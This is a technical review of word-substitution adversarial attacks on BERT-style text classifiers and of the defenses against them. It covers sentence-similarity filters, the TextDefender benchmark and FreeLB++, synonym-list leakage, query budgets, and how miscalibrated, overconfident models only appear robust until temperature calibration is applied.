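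They also suggest using sentence encoders that are more sensitive to small changes, such as DiffCSE, but a newer or generally better encoder is not always a better filter. They repeated the sentence test with four alternatives. The two that performed best on general benchmarks, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L12-v2, had the same problem as the Universal Sentence Encoder. Two smaller models trained on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better, even though the developers of one no longer recommended it because its embeddings were poor. That model still could not reliably separate right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms.

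Herel and colleagues built the Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE) for this purpose. It averages the sentence vectors of seven small classifiers, each trained on labeled text for a task such as sentiment, emotion or inference. Because "good" and "bad" lead to opposite sentiment labels, their vectors are far apart. With SPE, the "good" and "bad" movie sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.63, and the pair with "tasty" has one of 0.95.

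They then ran TextFooler against RoBERTa classifiers with three different sentence filters. One was BERTScore, which compares texts using BERT's internal vectors. For each combination of filter and dataset, five people rated 100 successful attacks. Dividing the paper's human-adjusted success rates by its ordinary ones gives the share of successes that kept the meaning:

| Dataset | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore | SPE |
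|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 27% | 29% | 45% |
| Hate speech tweets | 39% | 57% | 70% |
| MR | 43% | 42% | 69% |
| Yelp | 8% | 8% | 42% |

On Yelp, 92% of the attacks with either standard filter failed, worse than the "up to 70%" in the paper's abstract. BERTScore did at least as well as the Universal Sentence Encoder on three of the four datasets, although *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* called BERTScore "nearly ineffectual" as a constraint.

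SPE was clearly better on all four datasets and reduced attack success only slightly, for example from 96.4% to 89.0% on MR. But the raters were told to ignore typos and grammatical inconsistencies, so the results don't show whether SPE prevents wrong word endings. The raters also judged whether two texts had "similar" meanings, the wording that Morris and colleagues consider too lenient. SPE includes classifiers trained on Yelp reviews and other sentiment data, which suits it to reviews, but a filter for news topics might need different classifiers.

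SPE raised the attack success rate on MR from 0.3% to 12.6% with TFAdjusted's other limits in place, and people judged that 94% of the successful attacks kept the meaning. The 0.3% is suspiciously low, since Morris and colleagues reported 10.6% for TFAdjusted on the same dataset. The different target model could explain some of the gap, but Herel and colleagues may also have applied the 0.98 threshold on the stricter angular scale, which is easy to do by mistake with TextAttack's default settings.

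A language model could also replace the candidate list. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, propose this because they consider the output of many common word-level attacks neither valid nor natural. A large language model can choose a word based on the whole sentence, so it could avoid "urge" in the film review and still use it in the travel advice. But BERT's masked-word predictions also depend on the whole sentence, and they contained the fewest synonyms of the three methods that Chiang and Lee compared.

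## Eleven defenses under one set of attack limits

An attack that often uses bad synonyms can still help compare defenses if every defense is tested under the same constraints. Until 2021, developers of defenses mostly chose their own substitution sets, query budgets and limits on changed words, and tried only a few attacks. Li and colleagues tested eleven defenses for BERT under one set of limits and released their code as the TextDefender library. FreeLB++, their own version of embedding-space adversarial training, performed best overall. It allows larger changes to the embeddings than usual.

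The test texts came from AG News, where they average 44 words, and IMDB, where they average 208. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which here only swapped words and didn't introduce its usual typos.

### Four limits and the reasons for them

| Limit | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sentence similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Most candidates per word | 50 | 50 |
| Most words changed | 30% (about 13 words) | 10% (about 21 words) |
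| Query budget | 50 × text length (2,200 on average) | 50 × text length (10,400 on average) |

The similarity threshold comes from TextFooler. Li and colleagues describe it as a cosine, but it matches the angular threshold in TextAttack's code, which equals a cosine of 0.878.

They used experiments to set the limits on candidates per word and on the share of words an attack may change. They ran five greedy attacks on an undefended BERT model and raised the number of candidates per word while keeping the other settings fixed. BERT's accuracy fell quickly at first but hardly fell any further beyond 50 candidates, so they set the limit at 50. They set the share of changed words in the same way. They limited both because longer candidate lists contain worse synonyms, and because no defense could be expected to resist an attack that may change almost every word.

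A limit that costs the attacker little against undefended BERT may cost more against a defended model. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, provide data on this. Their defense trains on texts that a real attack has altered, and it penalizes differences between the model's internal vectors for original and altered texts. They ran TextFooler with different numbers of candidates on the short film reviews of MR:

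| Candidates per word | Undefended BERT: accuracy under attack | SemRoDe: accuracy under attack | Gain from the defense (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8% | 75.2% | −0.6 |
| 5 | 44.6% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 33.8% | 51.8% | 18.0 |
| 50 | 13.8% | 39.4% | 25.6 |
| 100 | 12.0% | 32.6% | 20.6 |

Going from 50 to 100 candidates lowers the undefended model's accuracy by 1.8 points and the defended model's by 6.8, and neither changes further at 150. An evaluator who stops at 50 because the undefended model's accuracy has leveled off will overstate this defense's gain by five points.

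The similarity threshold of 0.84 (an angle of 28.6 degrees) has little effect in the same experiments. Undefended BERT's accuracy under attack is 14.0% with a limit of 30 degrees and 13.6% with no effective limit. A limit of 15 degrees raises accuracy to 40.4%.

Li and colleagues present the limits as a way to ensure good adversarial examples, but they chose the limits based on accuracy under attack, not human ratings. Changing 13 words in a 44-word news item is a lot, and hardly any text changed that much would pass Hauser and colleagues' word-by-word test.

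A 10% limit seems to preserve most labels. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) used this limit on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages of text. Graduate students answered 74% of the questions correctly when TextFooler had successfully altered the text, compared with 85% for unaltered text.

### Queries allowed and queries used

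A greedy attack replaces each word at most once and tries up to 50 candidates for it, so the query budget is 50 queries per word, about as many as the attack can use.

In practice the attacks used far fewer queries than their budgets allowed. Against undefended BERT, TextFooler averaged 317 queries on AG News and 488 on IMDB. The highest averages against any defense were 662 on AG News and 2,372 on IMDB, or 30% and 23% of the average budgets. Many failed searches probably reach the limit on changed words before they run out of queries. On an average AG News text, ranking the words takes 44 queries and trying 50 candidates for each of 13 words takes 650, for a total of 694.

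A larger budget alone would therefore do little to improve these three attacks. But the budget rules out slower searches that could use the extra queries. Li and colleagues dropped the genetic and particle swarm attacks after preliminary runs because they were slow and did poorly within the budget. The budget for a 20-word MR review would be 1,000 queries, while the genetic search that Morris and colleagues ran on MR averaged 3,226.

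Later tests support the concern that small query budgets hide weaknesses. *TextHacker* (2022) found that, on BERT and IMDB, the genetic and particle swarm attacks were weak up to 2,000 queries and then improved rapidly. *LBA* (2026) introduces an attack that uses only the predicted label, and reports that the attack's success keeps rising with the budget on both MR and Yelp.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used a much larger budget in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They attacked models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Their beam search tests 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps, or up to 131,072 tests per input. They report that smaller budgets can make models look more robust than they are.

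Attacks can also be strong on a low query budget. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a language model fine-tuned to write adversarial examples. On film reviews, it succeeded 85.5% of the time with 48 queries per text, while an established attack succeeded 67.7% of the time with an average of 52. With a budget of 1,000 queries on IMDB, the attack in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) fooled BERT on at least 200 more texts out of 500 than the best earlier attack.

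Li and colleagues also treat a high average number of queries as a sign of robustness. This average adds little information beyond the attack success rate, because failed searches usually try more words than successful ones, so the average tends to rise when more attacks fail.

### From PGD to FreeLB++

PGD (projected gradient descent) searches for the most damaging shift δ in the word vectors, up to a maximum length ε, in several small steps:

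δ_(t+1) = Π [ δ_t + α · g(δ_t) / ‖g(δ_t)‖ ].

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, and α is the length of each step. If a step makes the shift longer than ε, the projection Π shortens it to that length. The model then trains on the final shift. FreeLB takes the same kind of steps but also computes at each one how the model's parameters should change. It applies all these changes together, so the model learns from the intermediate shifts as well as the last one.

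FreeLB++ removes the projection and takes more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The shift is still bounded, because t steps of length α move it at most tα from its starting point. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) lists TextDefender's default settings as a starting shift of 0.05 and steps of 0.03, so 30 steps produce a shift of at most 0.95.

With these settings, a maximum length of 1 would never come into play. This fits Li and colleagues' finding on AG News that ε = 1 gives the same results as no maximum at all:

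| Maximum shift ε | PGD: under TextFooler | PGD: under BERT-Attack | FreeLB: under TextFooler | FreeLB: under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1, or no maximum | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

At ε = 0.01, one default step already exceeds the limit, so further steps can only change the shift's direction. Larger shifts help PGD against both attacks but help FreeLB only against TextFooler.

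The number of steps also affects accuracy. Without the projection, accuracy on unaltered text peaked at 5 steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD. Li and colleagues suggest that more steps let the model explore more of the embedding space, but that too many produce training examples unlike the original text.

Formento and colleagues converted the shifted vectors back into words. After about 30 steps, "Tiger Woods already lost out on the majors" had become "Tiger Woods strong lost partners love the majors". The example may exaggerate the problem, since its reported step size is 5, far above TextDefender's default. But it suggests that large shifts teach a model to tolerate disruption in general rather than synonyms in particular. That could still help against TextFooler, because Chiang and Lee found that over 90% of its replacements on AG News had no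 WordNet connection to the original word.

### Training on regions around synonyms

ASCC and DNE aim the shifts at real words. For each word, they train on the convex hull of its vector and its synonyms' vectors, meaning every weighted average

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, "perfect" was at (1.0, 0.2) and "spotless" at (0.7, 0.6). Their convex hull is the line segment between them. It includes the midpoint (0.85, 0.4) and "spotless", which a shift of at most 0.1 from "perfect" could not reach. But the defender has to list the synonyms in advance, and if the attacker uses an unlisted word such as "immaculate", that word may lie outside the trained region.

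Earlier studies of these defenses gave the attacker and defender the same list. Li and colleagues instead used counter-fitted vectors for the attacker's synonyms and ordinary GloVe vectors for the defender's. They then tested what happens when the defense uses the attacker's list. They included SAFER, which averages predictions over copies of the text with random synonym swaps. The accuracies under attack on AG News were:

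| Defense | TextFooler, separate lists | TextFooler, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |

Undefended BERT scores 19.1% under TextFooler, so DNE gains 25.8 points with a shared list but only 9.6 with separate ones. More than 60% of the apparent benefit comes from knowing which words the attacker will try. A defender can't normally know this, and Li and colleagues recommend that future studies keep the lists separate.

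It is unclear how different the separate lists were. Li and colleagues report that 69.7% of the words in the defender's list also had entries in the attacker's, and that for these words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. Formento and colleagues compared candidates from the same two kinds of vectors and found that, on average, only 10.4% of the distinct candidates for a word appeared in both lists. If the lists are the same length, about 19% of the entries in each also appear in the other. Different list lengths or similarity cutoffs might explain the difference between the two results.

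An attacker who knew the defender's list could avoid every word on it. Li and colleagues did not run this attack. If the lists overlap heavily, DNE's 28.7% still includes some benefit from shared words, and the attack would probably lower it further.

### Results across three attacks

The other defenses in the benchmark fall into familiar groups. Data augmentation trains on texts that an attack has altered, and MixADA also trains on blends of training examples. TA-VAT and InfoBERT are further kinds of embedding-space training. RanMASK averages predictions over copies of the text with randomly hidden words. The table shows accuracy under attack, measured on 1,000 texts per dataset:

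| Defense | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: TextBugger | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: TextBugger | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
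| FreeLB | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| TA-VAT | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% | 19.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
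| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

SAFER and RanMASK average the copies' outputs here, because counting votes instead would block the greedy searches.

FreeLB++ has the highest score in five of the six columns, and its clean accuracy on AG News, 95.1%, is slightly above undefended BERT's 94.5%. But under BERT-Attack on AG News it comes seventh of the eleven defenses. Its 41.8% is well below RanMASK's 49.5%. It is also below FreeLB's 43.9%, though with 1,000 texts that gap could easily be chance. Li and colleagues do not explain why the advantage disappears in this case.

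A real attacker can try all three attacks and keep whichever works. A defense's accuracy against such an attacker can be no higher than its lowest accuracy under any one of them. On AG News this maximum is 41.8% for FreeLB++, 38.6% for data augmentation and 37.9% for RanMASK. FreeLB++ still comes first, but its lead over RanMASK shrinks from 13.6 points under TextFooler to 3.9. On IMDB its lead over SAFER is 1.4 points by this measure.

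Tuning also affected the ranking. Li and colleagues took the settings for the existing defenses from the original papers, most of which had not tuned them for these attacks. For FreeLB++, they chose a step count that gave the highest accuracy under the benchmark's own attacks. PGD scored 24.8% under TextFooler on AG News, the lowest of any defense, but it reached 45.2% in the experiment with larger shifts, which would put it second.

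### How later studies used the limits

Formento and colleagues adopted the limits on similarity, changed words and queries for their own comparison. Raman and colleagues kept the limits on changed words but otherwise left each attack's constraints alone, including its query budget. Both studies tested FreeLB++ on BERT and AG News, so their results can be set beside the original ones. Each cell shows accuracy under attack without a defense and then with FreeLB++:

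| Study | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 19.1% → 51.5% | 23.5% → 55.9% | 27.2% → 41.8% |
| Formento and colleagues | 30.4% → 52.8% | 41.4% → 51.6% | 45.8% → 54.8% |
| Raman and colleagues | 37.5% → 43.5% | 58.9% → 63.4% | 78.1% → 80.9% |

Undefended BERT scores anywhere from 27.2% to 78.1% under BERT-Attack, so scores from different papers aren't comparable just because the papers share some attack limits. FreeLB++ improves scores under TextFooler by 6.0 to 32.4 points. Raman and colleagues used 10 steps instead of 30, which may explain part of their smaller gain. But in their tests, a single step of embedding-space training did about as well as FreeLB++, at 44.3%.

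The gains are also smaller on short reviews. In Formento and colleagues' tests, FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.4% to 16.8% on SST-2 and from 13.8% to 16.4% on MR, but it lowered accuracy under TextBugger on MR from 5.8% to 3.8%. The gains may be smaller because a single word can carry the sentiment of a short review, while a news item usually contains many words that reveal its topic. Training with FreeLB++ on MR also took nearly 13 times as long as ordinary training.

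Wang and Lin argue that a benchmark with only two datasets and no defenses newer than 2021 is too narrow. They use six datasets, including inference and commonsense questions, and attack the entire test set instead of a sample. They run TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default constraints, but train PGD and FreeLB with TextDefender's default settings. They leave out ASCC and DNE because a defense should not depend on knowledge of how the attacker finds synonyms.

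On SST-2, PGD raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 8.7% for BERT and from 8.6% to 8.7% for DeBERTa, a newer model of the same kind. These settings use five steps, so the shift reaches at most 0.2 and never meets the limit of 1. Removing the limit on shift length is therefore not enough to make PGD effective on this dataset.

Other researchers adopted the measures but not the limits. *GenFighter* (2024) reports the same four scores. It measures clean accuracy on the full test set, and accuracy under attack, attack success rate and average queries on 1,000 sampled texts. However, it runs its attacks with a different library, OpenAttack. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) says the field has no established protocol. It sets no query limit because a lower budget would raise the measured accuracy.

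### Fixed attacks against new defenses

When one study tests several defenses against the same attacks, differences in their scores come from the defenses and how well they were tuned, not from attack limits that favored one of them. A common benchmark also makes it harder to give a defense the attacker's synonym list without disclosing it. But the benchmark's attacks don't change in response to a new defense, so developers can keep adjusting their methods until they do well against them.

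The attacks are also getting old. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares its defense for BERT with eleven others, but only under TextFooler, which dates from 2019. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS and acknowledges that TextAttack offers little support for newer methods. Wang and Lin give the same reason for their choice of attacks.

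Defenses can perform differently against other kinds of attack. Tamber and colleagues trained text-scoring models with several methods, including PGD, and found that robustness to one kind of attack often did not carry over to others. Combining the training methods worked better.

Formento and colleagues are unusual in trying to adapt attacks to their own defense. They first inserted characters or punctuation, but these attacks were much weaker than TextFooler even against undefended BERT, which kept 48.0% and 36.0% accuracy. The defended model's higher scores of 58.8% and 51.0% are therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an adaptive attack.

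Changing the search was more effective. A plain greedy search, which reconsiders every word at each step, lowered the defended model's accuracy on MR from about 39% to 27.4% and undefended BERT's from 13.8% to 10.2%. The defense still helped, but its gain shrank by about a third. Beam search lowered the defended model's accuracy to 28.2%. Formento and colleagues suggest that training on examples from only one kind of search may have limited the defense.

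None of these studies includes a similar test of FreeLB++. An attacker who knew how it worked could run a beam search and favor good synonyms whose vectors lie farther from the original word's than the shifts used in training. The attacker should also check that they can still use the model's confidence to identify helpful substitutions, because an overconfident model can make a greedy search fail without being more robust.

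## Overconfident models that only appear robust

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how much overconfidence alone can block a greedy attack. They took a DeBERTa classifier for Rotten Tomatoes (MR) film reviews, changed only how it turns its internal scores into confidence, and ran TextFooler again. Accuracy under attack rose from 17.82% to 54.35%, although the changed model gives every text the same label as before. They also found that one detail of the training procedure can accidentally cause the same overconfidence.

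### How a temperature hides the scores

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into confidences that add up to 1. Dividing the logits by a positive number T, the temperature, gives

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T).

The largest logit stays the largest at any temperature, so the predicted label never changes. A temperature far below 1 pushes the confidence in that label toward 1, and a very high temperature makes the class probabilities nearly equal.

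With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap d between the logits:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)).

Suppose a positive review has logits of (2, 0) and a substitution changes them to (1.2, 0). At a temperature of 1, the model's confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.77, so the attack keeps the substitution. At a temperature of 0.01, the gaps between the logits become 200 and 120, and the two confidences differ by so little that the computer stores both as exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, confidence rounds to 1 whenever the scaled gap exceeds about 17. At a temperature of 0.01, that includes every text the original model classified with more than about 54% confidence.

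Suppose a second substitution lowers the gap by another 1.4, so that the two together bring it to −0.2 and flip the label. At a temperature of 1, the attack keeps the first substitution and then finds the second. At 0.01, neither substitution seems to have any effect alone, so the attack drops both and fails, even though the adversarial example still exists.

Overconfidence also disrupts the order in which TextFooler tries the words. Raina and colleagues ranked the words of each review by importance, once using the original model and once using the overconfident one. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

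Extreme underconfidence had a smaller effect on these reviews. With the model's average confidence lowered to 50.00007%, accuracy under TextFooler rose only to 20.98%, possibly because 32-bit numbers can still represent about a dozen values between 50% and that average, which gives the search some guidance. On AG News, which has four classes, underconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 59.17%, and overconfidence raised it to 84.79%.

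Overconfidence affected BAE much less than it affected TextFooler. BAE's attacks left the normal film-review model with 31.39% accuracy and the overconfident one with 37.71%. BAE often proposes words that change the sentiment of a text, so a single substitution may flip the label without guidance from the model's scores.

### Overconfidence by accident

Raina and colleagues noticed the problem while adapting DDi, an adversarial training method from image recognition, to text. DDi combines the gradients from several adversarial examples to decide how to update the model. On unaltered reviews, the resulting classifier was only 87.90% accurate, but its average confidence was 99.97%.

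They traced this to gradient normalization, which rescales the gradient for the model's parameters to a length of 1 at every training step. Normalization had the same effect without adversarial training, raising the ordinary classifier's average confidence from 97.08% to 99.96%.

The paper does not explain why, but the usual training loss suggests a reason. This loss is −log P, where P is the model's confidence in the correct class, and its gradient with respect to that class's logit is P − 1. The gradient is −0.12 at a confidence of 0.88 and −0.001 at 0.999, so a model normally changes very little once it classifies its training texts confidently. Normalization enlarges these small gradients, so training keeps widening the gaps between logits. Gradient clipping, which shortens long gradients but leaves short ones unchanged, kept average confidence at 97.02%, as expected under this explanation.

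PGD, the embedding-space training method described earlier, also divides a gradient by its length, but only to set the size of each shift in the word vectors, which does not cause the overconfidence. The ordinary PGD model had an average confidence of 97.56% and an accuracy under TextFooler of 19.92%. When Raina and colleagues also normalized the gradient for the model's parameters, that accuracy rose to 58.02%. A developer who used that setting could easily credit PGD with the whole gain.

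### Masked gradients and their warning signs

Image researchers had already found defenses that block an attack's search by leaving it without useful gradients to follow, a problem they call gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. New attacks circumvented six of the seven completely and the other partially.

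One of these defenses, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, which breaks the gradient. An attack by the defense's developers left the model with 50% accuracy. An attack that computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding reduced accuracy to 0%. Adversarial training with PGD on pixels was one of the two defenses that did not rely on masking gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on the same set of images. So adversarial training does not have to mask gradients, although a particular version of it may.

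The paper lists five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack that takes many steps.
- An attack that can't see inside the model does better than one that can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based search missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

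Raina and colleagues' results show something close to the second sign. They attacked the DDi model directly and also tested it on adversarial texts made for the ordinary classifier. The reused texts lowered accuracy more, although the direct attack should do better because it searches for the DDi model's own mistakes. Accuracy was 50.00% on the reused PWWS texts and 61.07% under a direct PWWS attack. With DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, the figures were 48.53% and 66.73%. The gap was smaller with TextFooler, at 52.47% and 56.54%.

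Reusing texts from another model can therefore reveal a blocked search, but it does not measure how robust the tested model is. A better direct attack with TextFooler, described below, lowered the DDi model's accuracy to 18.36%. An evaluator who relied on the reused texts would have overstated the model's accuracy under attack by at least 34 percentage points.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend looking for such an attack by studying the defense and its code for weaknesses, then choosing an objective that the search can optimize. They also recommend trying the simplest attack first and using each failure to improve the next attempt. Many of the evaluations they examined had instead reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defense.

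They also recommend checking that the objective is consistent, meaning that a higher value always means the attack is closer to success. Rounded confidence fails this check because it can stay at 1 while the text moves much closer to the wrong label. An evaluator who can see the logits could use the gap between them instead. Dividing the logits by a temperature changes the size of all the gaps but not their order, so the search would still favor the same substitutions.

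### Attacking at a better temperature

Raina and colleagues have the attacker undo the overconfidence by choosing a new temperature. The attacker searches for adversarial texts on a rescaled copy of the model and then submits them to the original. Rescaling does not change the model's predicted labels, so a text that fools the copy also fools the original.

The simpler method is calibration, which adjusts confidence to match how often the model is right. The attacker picks the temperature that minimizes the average −log P of the correct class on a set of labeled, unaltered texts. For the deliberately overconfident classifier, calibration reduced average confidence from 99.98% to 90.36%, close to its accuracy of 88.96%.

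The table shows accuracy under attack on the film reviews before and after calibration:

| Model | Average confidence on unaltered text | TextFooler: before | TextFooler: after | PWWS: before | PWWS: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.08% | 17.82% | 17.80% | 20.42% | 20.46% |
| PGD | 97.56% | 19.92% | 19.90% | 26.70% | 26.74% |
| FreeLB | not reported | 19.51% | 19.50% | 24.55% | 24.35% |
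| Ordinary, made overconfident | 99.98% | 54.35% | 17.82% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalization | 99.96% | 47.22% | 18.79% | 53.03% | 21.36% |
| DDi | 99.97% | 56.54% | 18.36% | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| PGD, with gradient normalization | 99.96% | 58.02% | 17.73% | 64.45% | 25.20% |

Calibration removed all of the apparent gain from the deliberate temperature change under TextFooler. PGD with gradient normalization also lost all of its gain under TextFooler but kept almost 5 points under PWWS. DDi kept a gain of less than 1 point under TextFooler and 2.6 points under PWWS.

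Calibration did not work on the underconfident model, whose average confidence stayed at 50%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is hard to find because it must lie in the narrow range between 0 and 1. The reported confidences imply a temperature of roughly one millionth, which a search starting near 1 could easily miss.

Their second method runs DeepWordBug on validation texts at different temperatures and chooses the temperature that lowers accuracy most. This brought the underconfident model's accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.82%. On the DDi model it did no better than calibration, leaving 18.88% accuracy. It also takes many more queries, and an online service might notice so many similar texts. Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness evaluation include at least simple calibration.

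A badly fitted calibration can make a model appear even more robust than it is. Raina and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, another way of adjusting the scores, which raised the underconfident model's accuracy under TextFooler from 20.98% to 70.33%. An evaluator should therefore also attack the unscaled model and count an input as broken if any attack succeeds.

An outside attacker may not be able to see the logits. If a service returns only confidences rounded to 1, or a defense reports only votes, rescaling can't recover the lost differences. The attacker can still use a search that needs only the predicted label, or reuse adversarial texts made against another model. The reused texts described above fooled the DDi model about half the time.

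### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also propose a defense that trains the model at a high temperature and uses it at the normal temperature of 1. At a training temperature of 200, the model needs a logit gap of 400 to reach 88% confidence, compared with 2 at a temperature of 1, so training pushes the logits much further apart.

The resulting model is extremely overconfident at a temperature of 1, so it needs the same check. On the film reviews, its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.62% before calibration and 26.83% after. A model trained the same way at a temperature of 1 scored 18.79% after calibration. The real gain is therefore about 8 points, roughly a fifth of the apparent 38.

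Texts made to attack the ordinary classifier left the high-temperature model with 46.90% accuracy, while the direct attack on the calibrated model reduced accuracy to 26.83%. The direct attack is stronger here, as expected when nothing blocks the search.

Raina and colleagues suggest that the wider gaps between logits make it harder for an attack to reach the boundary between classes. But wider gaps alone can't protect a model, because multiplying every logit by 200 widens the gaps without changing any prediction, and each substitution then moves the logits 200 times as far. The defense works only if training widens the gaps more than it increases the effect of substitutions. They do not measure this and leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

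The evidence also varies by dataset. For each one, the table compares training at a temperature of 1 with the higher temperature that did best under TextFooler, all after calibration:

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Best higher temperature | Accuracy at that temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment | 18.79% | 200 | 26.83% |
| Emotion | Emotion in tweets | 6.53% | 200 | 11.82% |
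| CoLA | Grammatical acceptability | 5.43% | 10 | 9.17% |
| QNLI | Whether a text answers a question | 20.71% | 50 | 23.46% |
| MRPC | Paraphrase | 38.83% | 10 | 43.92% |
| AG News | News topic | 29.46% | 1.5 | 29.08% |

These gains are somewhat overstated because the table reports the best of several temperatures for each dataset. Repeated runs also varied by several points on some datasets. On Emotion, the gain came with a 7-point drop in accuracy on unaltered text. A temperature of 20 caused no such drop, but accuracy under TextFooler was then 6.42%, slightly below the 6.53% at a temperature of 1.

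On the full AG News dataset, a training temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler to 23.50%. But when Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 news items, a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under the attack from 32.33% to 38.33%. They do not know why the results on the full dataset differ.

Wang and Lin found that training at a high temperature beat the other defenses in their benchmark, including PGD and FreeLB. They trained at a temperature of 10 and ran the attacks with TextAttack's default settings. Their description of the setup doesn't mention calibrating the models before the attacks. If they didn't, part of the lead could come from overconfidence that blocked the attacks' search for adversarial examples.

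A single attack can greatly overestimate an image model's robustness. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained an image classifier at a temperature of 50 and attacked it at 1. It kept 93.04% accuracy under a PGD attack but only 36.13% under a C&W attack with the same limit on pixel changes. The model's true accuracy within that limit is therefore at most 36.13%, and PGD missed adversarial examples for more than half of the images. When the same model was trained at a temperature of 1, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 0%, compared with 19.19% for C&W.

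Xuan and colleagues argue that attacking at a temperature of 1 leaves the attack's gradients at full strength. But for a model trained at a temperature of 50, the gradients probably almost vanish, because the model's wide logit gaps push its confidence very close to 1. Repeating the PGD attack at a temperature of 50, or after calibration, would test this.

### What this means for embedding-trained models

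Ordinary PGD and FreeLB do not owe their gains on the film reviews to extreme confidence, since calibration left their scores almost unchanged. But the gains under TextFooler are only about 2 points. They are larger under PWWS, at 6.3 points for PGD and 4.1 for FreeLB. Raina and colleagues trained both with TextDefender's default of five steps, and the results under TextFooler differ greatly between datasets:

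| Dataset | No defense | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.82% | 19.92% | 19.51% |
| Emotion | 5.77% | 4.88% | 4.93% |
| AG News | 31.63% | 45.86% | 44.13% |

The paper reports how calibration affects ordinary PGD and FreeLB only for Rotten Tomatoes. The AG News gains of 12 to 14 points may well be real, but they have not been checked in the same way.

Embedding-space training also did not improve accuracy under TextFooler when Raina and colleagues combined it with a high training temperature. On the film reviews, accuracy after calibration was 26.83% with the high temperature alone, 24.55% with PGD added and 25.17% with FreeLB added. These differences are within the variation between runs.

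Taking more steps in the embedding space may bring a larger real gain. With three adversarial examples per update, Raina and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps that DDi used to find each one:

| PGD steps | Accuracy under PWWS before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| 5 | 55.53% | 31.08% |
| 7 | 40.06% | 31.21% |

The seven-step model looks the least robust before calibration but is as robust as any of the three afterward, about 11 points above the undefended classifier. An evaluator who skipped calibration would have chosen the three-step model, which is the least robust after calibration. But the results before calibration varied widely between runs, and DDi differs from PGD and FreeLB in how it updates the model.

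This indirectly supports FreeLB++, which takes up to 30 steps. Raina and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, and there is no known temperature test of it, although one may exist. Its gain of 32 points under TextFooler on AG News could in principle come from overconfidence, which added 53 points to an undefended model on the same dataset.

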